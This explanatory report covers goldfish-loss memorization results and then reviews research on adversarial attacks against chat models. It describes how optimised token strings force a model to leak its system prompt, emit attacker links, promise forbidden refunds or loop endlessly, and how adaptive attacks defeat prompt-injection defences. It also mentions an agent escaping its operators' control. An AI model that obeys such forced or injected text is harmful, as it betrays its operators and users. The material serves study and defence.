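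One possible reason is dilution, since the repetitions were spread over trillions of tokens instead of the 83 billion in the tests by Xu and colleagues. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, found evidence of such an effect in Pythia, an older family of models. Training on other text continually counteracted the models' memorization of repeated sequences. Training a second Apertus with the standard loss would settle the question but would be very expensive. For now, the smaller controlled comparisons are better evidence that the goldfish loss itself reduces copying.

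Apertus did memorize some text. Of 10,672 planted excerpts, 22 had a Rouge-L score of at least 0.7, and all 22 came from famous works such as Shakespeare's plays, Keats's poems, the Bible and the US Constitution. These works also appear many times elsewhere in the training text, in slightly different forms. The planted excerpts had a line break about every 21.5 tokens, but web versions often break lines in different places. Every stretch of 50 tokens in the planted version contains at least two line breaks, and if a web version lacks them, the two masks rarely match. With h = 13 instead of 50, about a third of the tokens on each line would have had the same mask in both versions.

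Xu and colleagues could not have seen much of this problem in their tests, because the web text they used overlapped very little with the excerpts. To test for it directly, the Apertus developers planted random token sequences behind varying prefixes designed to get around the hash. They also planted a version of the *FictionalQA* documents, which cover 100 events in 15 documents each, with some repeated 10, 100 or 1,000 times. These let researchers study what the model learns beyond the wording.

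Using the goldfish loss only late in training, as Hans and colleagues suggested, would leave early text unprotected if the effects of early exposure last. The evidence on whether they last is mixed. Among the most strongly memorized excerpts, those from the first 9 trillion tokens of training had higher scores than those added later, though the two sets of books may have differed in difficulty. Eichin and colleagues likewise found that much of the memorization in Pythia took place very early, but Xu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which models retained later text better.

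### Why masking one token in fifty can be enough

The formula for the probability of a perfect copy shows what such a light mask relies on, again with a probability of 0.999 for each supervised token and q for each masked one:

| Drop frequency and length | Masked tokens | Perfect copy, q = 0.95 | Perfect copy, q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 4, 256 tokens | 64 | 3.1% | practically zero |
| k = 50, 256 tokens | about 5 | 60% | 2.2% |
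| k = 50, 500 tokens | 10 | 37% | 0.06% |

At k = 4, the goldfish loss masks so many tokens that the model is unlikely to copy a long passage, even if each masked token is easy to guess. At k = 50, it masks only about five tokens in 256, so protection depends on how hard those are to guess. A novel is therefore much safer than a software licence or a standard form, where the model may guess all five correctly. Hernández-Cano and colleagues found high scores on tables, recipe lists and contents pages, although they attribute these to the model learning a template.

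The results of Xu and colleagues also show that a wrong guess disrupts the text that follows it. If their models had resumed the original text after every wrong guess, about 98% of the tokens would still have matched, and Rouge-L would have been close to 1. The actual scores were below 0.4, so the models usually failed to return to the original text. An attacker who corrects the wrong guesses might prevent this, and at k = 50 there are few to correct. The Apertus tests used ordinary ways of generating text and did not include beam search.

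Better models are also better at guessing. If q rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the chance of a perfect 256-token copy at k = 50 rises from 2.2% to 12.5%. This may partly explain why scores rose slightly with model size in the tests by Xu and colleagues. So a value of k that is safe for one model may be too high for a more capable one.

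## Forcing a chat model to produce chosen output

Most research on optimised attacks in 2023 dealt with jailbreaks, which make a model produce harmful content that its developers trained it to refuse. Geiping and colleagues asked more broadly whether users who can enter free text can force a model to produce any output it is capable of producing. If a chatbot only returns text to the person who typed the prompt, the worst outcome is that this person reads something they shouldn't. The harm can be greater when a program acts on the output, for instance by sending emails, paying refunds or steering a robot.

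### How the search works

An attack of this kind has a fixed context (the system prompt, the markers between speakers and any ordinary user text), a number of attack tokens that the search may change, and a target, which is the output the attacker wants. For most targets, the search looks for the attack tokens x that minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{c,t}\big[-\log P(t \mid c, x)\big]$$

where c is the context and t the target. This resembles the training loss, but the gradient-guided search lowers it by swapping attack tokens instead of shifting weights.

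When the attacker can't see the context, as with a secret system prompt, the search averages over many sample contexts. Geiping and colleagues then test the resulting attack on contexts the search didn't use. They call an attack universal if it works regardless of context.

They tested mainly on Llama-2-7B-chat, a small open model that Meta released in 2023 after extensive safety training. They kept Meta's default system prompt, which Meta later withdrew because it made the model refuse too many harmless requests.

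Their first target was a sequence of random numbers. The model normally had practically no chance of writing it, but under attack it did so in every sample, and the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2 behaved similarly. Safety training did not specifically discourage this output, since the numbers are harmless, but the same method also made the model swear at the user and name a television character as president of the United States.

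### What the success rate measures

For each attack, Geiping and colleagues sampled 50 replies and measured the share of the target text that each one contained. The attack success rate is the average of these shares. A rate of 90% can mean that 45 replies contained the whole target and five contained none of it, or that every reply contained 90% of it. This difference hardly matters when the target is a secret system prompt, but a web address missing a tenth of its characters is useless.

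The rate also describes a single attack that the search had already found, so it doesn't show how often a new search would succeed or whether the same tokens would work on another model. It measures only the text a model writes, not whether the model takes an action such as issuing a refund.

### Four kinds of forced output

Extraction attacks tried to make the model reveal its own system prompt, despite explicit instructions never to do so. One universal attack made it repeat system prompts that had not been used in the search for the attack, with a success rate of 90.4%. In a further experiment with other system prompts, attacks on the same model scored between 63% and 82%, and one on the 13-billion-weight version scored 62%. Many chat applications consist of little more than a system prompt, so a competitor who obtains it can copy the product. Geiping and colleagues also combined the leak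 with a command to email the prompt to the attacker using an imaginary email tool, and this version scored 54.7%.

In one example of misdirection, the user asks the model to translate a string of Chinese characters. The string is gibberish, but the model replies with a web address the attacker chose. Someone who doesn't read Chinese could plausibly copy such a string from a website and trust the link.

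In another example, the user is the attacker. Geiping and colleagues set up a car dealer's chatbot with instructions that all sales were final, that its answers were legally binding and that it must never grant a refund. The attack made the 7-billion-weight model promise a full refund in every sample and the 70-billion-weight model in 41% of samples. The example is loosely based on a real case from December 2023, when members of the public got a car dealership's chatbot to make absurd statements without using an optimiser. A dealer could avoid the loss by having a person or an ordinary program approve refunds, and Geiping and colleagues similarly conclude that such models should not execute decisions on their own.

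**Denial of service.** The attacker wants to waste the operator's computing power. The target output was a short phrase repeated many times. Once the model began repeating it, the output turned into gibberish and continued at length. The average reply grew about 47-fold, from 128 tokens to 6,019. The longest reply without an attack was 178 tokens. This is the easiest of the four problems to contain, because an operator can cap the length of replies.

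A chat model ends its reply by generating a special token. Geiping and colleagues found attacks that made the model generate this token immediately, whatever text came before, and several worked every time. This is a nuisance in a chatbot, but an attacker could also use it to interrupt an automated agent in the middle of a task. Geiping and colleagues note that the same method might offer a way to stop an agent that had escaped its operators' control.

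### Why the attacks might work

The attack strings look random but share some features, most commonly fragments of computer code. Geiping and colleagues think these fragments lead the model to continue the text as if it were running a program, where the rules it learned for conversation don't apply. They expect this weakness to be hard to remove because developers want the same model to handle both conversation and code.

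Other attacks obscure which words are the user's and which are the model's, using text that resembles the markers around a user's message or unclosed brackets. The model often closes the bracket in its reply and then returns to normal behaviour, as if the forced words had been part of the user's message. Many attacks also include German, Russian or Chinese words. Those on the car dealer's chatbot contain a striking number of invented people who seem to give orders, and Geiping and colleagues suspect that the safety training included too few examples of persuasion.

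Some recurring tokens are "glitch tokens". Developers build a model's vocabulary from a sample of text, and if that sample contains odd strings repeated on web pages, those strings can become tokens. These tokens then rarely appear in training, and the model's response to them is hard to predict. Developers could prevent this particular weakness by checking the vocabulary.

These explanations come mainly from reading successful attacks and counting their tokens, which can't show that a feature caused the success. Geiping and colleagues also ran a more direct test by limiting the tokens the search could use. Attacks that extracted the system prompt became less effective without code tokens, or with English words alone, but they still worked. Attacks without any letters worked slightly better than those from the standard token set. They therefore caution that they see no evidence that any of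 these strategies is necessary, so a developer who blocked one should expect the search to find another.

### Where the attacks failed

The search optimizes only what its loss measures. Geiping and colleagues searched for prompts that made a list of standard refusals unlikely, hoping the model would comply. The model still refused, but in Shakespearean English, which avoided the listed phrases.

The search also worked poorly when limited to very small sets of tokens. It found some working attacks using only 94 single characters, but had trouble with the 64 tokens that print as invisible text, which would have been useful for hiding an attack. Difficulty also varied with the target, and the refund attack scored under 10% without letters.

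Forcing longer target text took more attack tokens. The results were noisy, but the number of attack tokens may have to grow faster than the target's length, which would limit how much text an attacker can force within a model's maximum input length. A better search method might raise that limit.

Finally, the model sometimes recovered after swearing at the user, by asking why the user had said such a thing or adding that it could not comply. A human reader would notice the contradiction, but a program that acts on the first line of a reply would miss it.

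### A theorem about long prompts

Geiping and colleagues conclude that operators must treat any output generated from user input as insecure, and add, "Fundamentally, there might be no fix for this." Their experiments alone can't support a claim this general. They attacked small open models with known weights and no added defences, and did not run the more computationally demanding attacks that transfer to closed models.

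For theoretical support they cite Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. The theorem treats a model as a mixture of an ill-behaved part with weight α and a well-behaved part with weight 1 − α:

$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha)P_+$$

Safety training makes α small, but a prompt changes the balance. Suppose that α is one in a million and that each sentence of a prompt is 150 times as likely under the ill-behaved part as under the well-behaved one. After three such sentences, the odds are 150<sup>3</sup> to a million, or about 3.4 to 1 in favour of the ill-behaved part. After four, they are about 500 to 1. In general, a misaligning prompt exists with a length, in sentences, of

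$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha}+\log\frac{1}{\epsilon}+\log 4\right)$$

where β measures how strongly each sentence distinguishes the two parts on average, and ε is how close the model's behaviour must come to that of the ill-behaved part. Because α appears inside a logarithm, making bad behaviour a thousand times rarer adds only 6.9/β sentences. With the values that Wolf and colleagues estimated for Llama models, and ε at 0.1, the formula gives between two and seven sentences.

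The proof makes the strong assumptions that the ill-behaved part keeps behaving badly after any prompt and that the two parts stay distinguishable however long the prompt becomes. The theorem might not apply to a model whose well-behaved part assigned malicious prompts as high a probability as the ill-behaved part did, for example because training had shown it many such prompts followed by refusals. Those prompts would then do little to shift the model toward its ill-behaved part. Wolf and colleagues could not isolate the two parts in a real model, so they used a copy trained to behave badly as a stand-in. Prompts generated by that copy made Llama-2-13B-chat behave badly within a few sentences.

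The theorem is also narrower than the question of whether a model can be forced to produce arbitrary output. It concerns the kind of behaviour in the model's next sentence, whereas Geiping and colleagues forced exact strings. It assumes fixed weights and does not cover a separate filter that reads the prompt first or a program that blocks certain actions afterwards. Limiting prompt length may also protect a model in theory, since forcing a better-aligned model takes a longer prompt.

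### Defences that Wen and colleagues tested in 2023

Wen is third author on *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023), which tested four simple defences against optimised jailbreaks on models with about seven billion weights.

A perplexity filter rejects prompts that a language model finds very improbable, so it is suited to catching attacks that look like gibberish. Paraphrasing has another model reword the prompt before the chat model sees it. Retokenization splits the prompt into smaller tokens than usual, to break up combinations the attack depends on. The fourth defence, a form of adversarial training that takes little compute, adds harmful prompts paired with refusals to the training data.

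| Defence and model | Attack success before | Attack success after | Cost in normal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter, Vicuna | 79% | 0% (caught every attack) | rejects 11% of ordinary prompts |
| Paraphrasing, Vicuna | 79% | 5% | answer quality falls by about 10% |
| Retokenization, Vicuna | 79% | 52% | quality score falls from 54 to 48 |
| Training on harmful prompts, Alpaca | 96% | 95% | quality score falls from 49 to 47 |

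Paraphrasing cut the attack's success rate on Vicuna to 5%, the same as for harmful requests without an attack. On Alpaca the rate was 88% with paraphrasing, slightly below the 95% without an attack, because the paraphrasing model sometimes refused to reword a harmful prompt. The training defence failed partly because Jain and colleagues had to use prompts written by people. A single optimised attack could take hours to produce, too long to make enough of them for training.

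An attacker who knows about a defence can try to work around it. Jain and colleagues made the search look for text that was both probable and a successful jailbreak, but it mostly failed at one or the other. The most effective of these attacks succeeded 52% of the time, but only 32% got past a stricter filter that checks the prompt in short stretches. An attacker with access to the paraphrasing model could defeat paraphrasing more easily, because the search found an input that made this model return an attack string intact. Jain and colleagues were cautiously optimistic because the search methods of the time were slow and weak, but they left open whether better ones would follow.

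Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, were more pessimistic. They point out that after a decade of work, researchers still can't make image classifiers fully robust to tiny changes in pixels, a much narrower problem than defending against arbitrary text. They also present the opposing views that newer models are harder to attack and that several imperfect safeguards together may reduce failures enough. They reply that this progress is against average attacks, and that the strongest ones remain almost as effective as before.

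### Defences against prompt injection in 2026

Much of the recent work concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or other material that a model reads while working for someone else. In *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) showed that defences that had stopped fixed attacks often failed against attacks adapted to them.

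*Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which Geiping co-supervised, presents a defence that changes how the model reads untrusted text. A language model has many attention heads, components that determine how much each token draws on the tokens before it. The defence labels each token as trusted or untrusted and learns how much to reduce each head's attention to the untrusted ones. If a head attends equally to the user's request and to an instruction hidden in a page, a factor of 0.1 on the instruction reduces its share of the attention from 50% to 9%. Other heads can still read the page, so the model can summarise it.

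The comparison included SecAlign, an earlier defence that trains a model to prefer the user's instructions over injected ones:

| Model | Fixed attacks | Strongest adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0% | 97% |
| GPT-OSS-20B with SecAlign | 0% | 85% |
| GPT-OSS-20B with Heads of Security | 0% | 10% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 16% | 99% |
| Llama-3.3-70B with SecAlign | 5% | 82% |
| Llama-3.3-70B with Heads of Security | 0% | 1% |
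| GPT-5.6-Luna | 0% | 36% |

The two models performed about the same against fixed attacks, although adaptive attacks defeat one almost every time and mostly fail against the other. The low figures for the new defence may somewhat overstate its strength, because an automated attacker learns from its successes and had very few here. When Shilov, Yang and colleagues gave an attacker access to the weights, it reached a 50% success rate, though it needed about three times as much computation as against the undefended model. They still call prompt injection "largely unsolved".

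*Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a training method that defends against injected instructions. A model first falls for the instructions, a stronger model explains what went wrong, and the first model is trained on the explanations. On a standard test with fixed attacks, the attack success rate fell from 7.6% to 1.3% for a Llama model and from 17% to 1% for a Qwen model. Under adaptive attack, the rate stayed below 20%, compared with over 60% for a version of SecAlign.

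Laboratories' own figures for resistance to attacks have improved quickly, but they depend on the setting and the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports from Anthropic's system card that 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, all failed in a coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. Within 200 attempts, the success rate rose to 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. An attacker can make that many attempts by sending many emails or editing many web pages.

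By May, attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 as a browser agent succeeded 31.5% of the time without safeguards and 0.5% with them, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attack on the later Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, 2.0% of attacks on Opus 5 succeeded within 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model to date on an external prompt-injection benchmark.

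Zero successes in 129 scenarios is a strong result, but a true success rate of 2.3% would still produce it about one time in twenty. Results also depend on the attacker's methods. Anthropic's earlier browser test, in which improved safeguards cut the success rate against Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4%, used an attacker that tries and combines techniques already known to work. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 covers only known attacks on connectors, the links between a model and outside services. A new kind of attack might succeed more often than either test suggests, and OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

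Operators can also limit the damage when an attack succeeds. Wang and colleagues describe defences that run an agent in an isolated environment, restrict its tools or control where information may flow. These defences take considerable engineering and may not transfer between applications. But they can work even if an attacker controls every word the model writes, because an assistant without permission to send email, for example, can't forward an inbox.
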